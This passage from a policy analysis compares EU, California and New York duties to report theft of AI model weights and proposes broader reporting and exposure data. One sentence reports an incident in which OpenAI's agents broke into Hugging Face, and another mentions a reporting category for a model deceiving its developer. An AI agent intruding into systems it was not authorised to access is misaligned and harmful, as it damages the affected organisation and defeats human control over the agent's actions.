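Better data would make it easier to choose defences, and a legal duty to report thefts is the most obvious way to get that data. The reporting duties in the EU, California and New York differ most on whether they cover the theft of model weights.

| | EU code of practice | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report a theft of weights? | Yes | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
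| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What the public learns | Reports are confidential | Yearly anonymous totals, starting in 2027 | Yearly anonymous totals, starting in 2028 |

The EU's incident-reporting rules are the most useful for estimating a base rate. According to AI Frontiers, the "serious incidents" that companies must report include the exfiltration of model weights. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* also lists model theft among the risks developers should guard against. After the first report, a company sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Those updates would have been useful in the Fireworks case, where the first notice did not mention the access to weights.

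The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to meet its duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

If a thief copied a $5 billion model, the developer would not have to report the theft under these California and New York laws unless somebody got hurt. Both laws have a separate category for disasters that cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it covers harm done by a model, such as an attack it carries out unsupervised, not the model's value to its owner. If a stolen model injured someone a year later, the developer would first have to learn of the injury and connect it to the theft.

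New York and California both narrowed earlier, broader versions of their laws. New York's law, as first signed in December 2025, covered theft of weights that showed an increased risk of serious harm, according to the National Law Review. The 2026 rewrite dropped this and adopted California's definition. An analysis for the California Legislature records a similar change there, which limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but this adds little if most thefts cause no injury and so never have to be reported.

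Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that developers should have to report model theft even when it has caused no harm. They wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that arguably did not have to be reported under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The only reporting category that might cover it applies only if a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They point out that nobody can judge whether an incident meets that test without the facts a report would supply.

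A broader reporting duty would reveal only the thefts that developers notice, and detecting the others would require better monitoring. Suppose developers notice half of all thefts and make half of those public, so a quarter of all thefts become known. A duty to report every theft they notice would raise that share to a half. A year in which five developers reported nothing would then count as 2.5 organisation-years without a theft, instead of 1.25.

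The public would also need to see the totals. California's emergency services office can leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security or trade secrets. There are so few developers that readers might guess whose model was stolen even if a single theft were published without the developer's name. Even a statement that no developer had reported a theft would be valuable, provided developers had to report thefts.

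Several other gaps would remain. The state laws apply only to companies that train the largest models, so a host such as Fireworks would not have to report access to its customers' weights. Stolen keys, hijacked processors and distillation campaigns fall outside the state definitions unless they lead to one of the listed harms. Failed attempts are also excluded, although the number of serious attempts is one of the figures analysts most lack. Each developer could report on a short yearly form how many intruders reached systems connected to its weights, how it discovered them and how many sites held copies of the weights. Analysts would then have data on both events and exposure, which they need to estimate a base rate.

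Companies reasonably object that reporting takes staff away from dealing with the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice followed by a full report, with periodic anonymous reports for less urgent incidents. They also warn that a duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems, if investigating less leaves them with less to report. The EU code partly deals with this by having companies track relevant information before anything goes wrong, since the records may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident.
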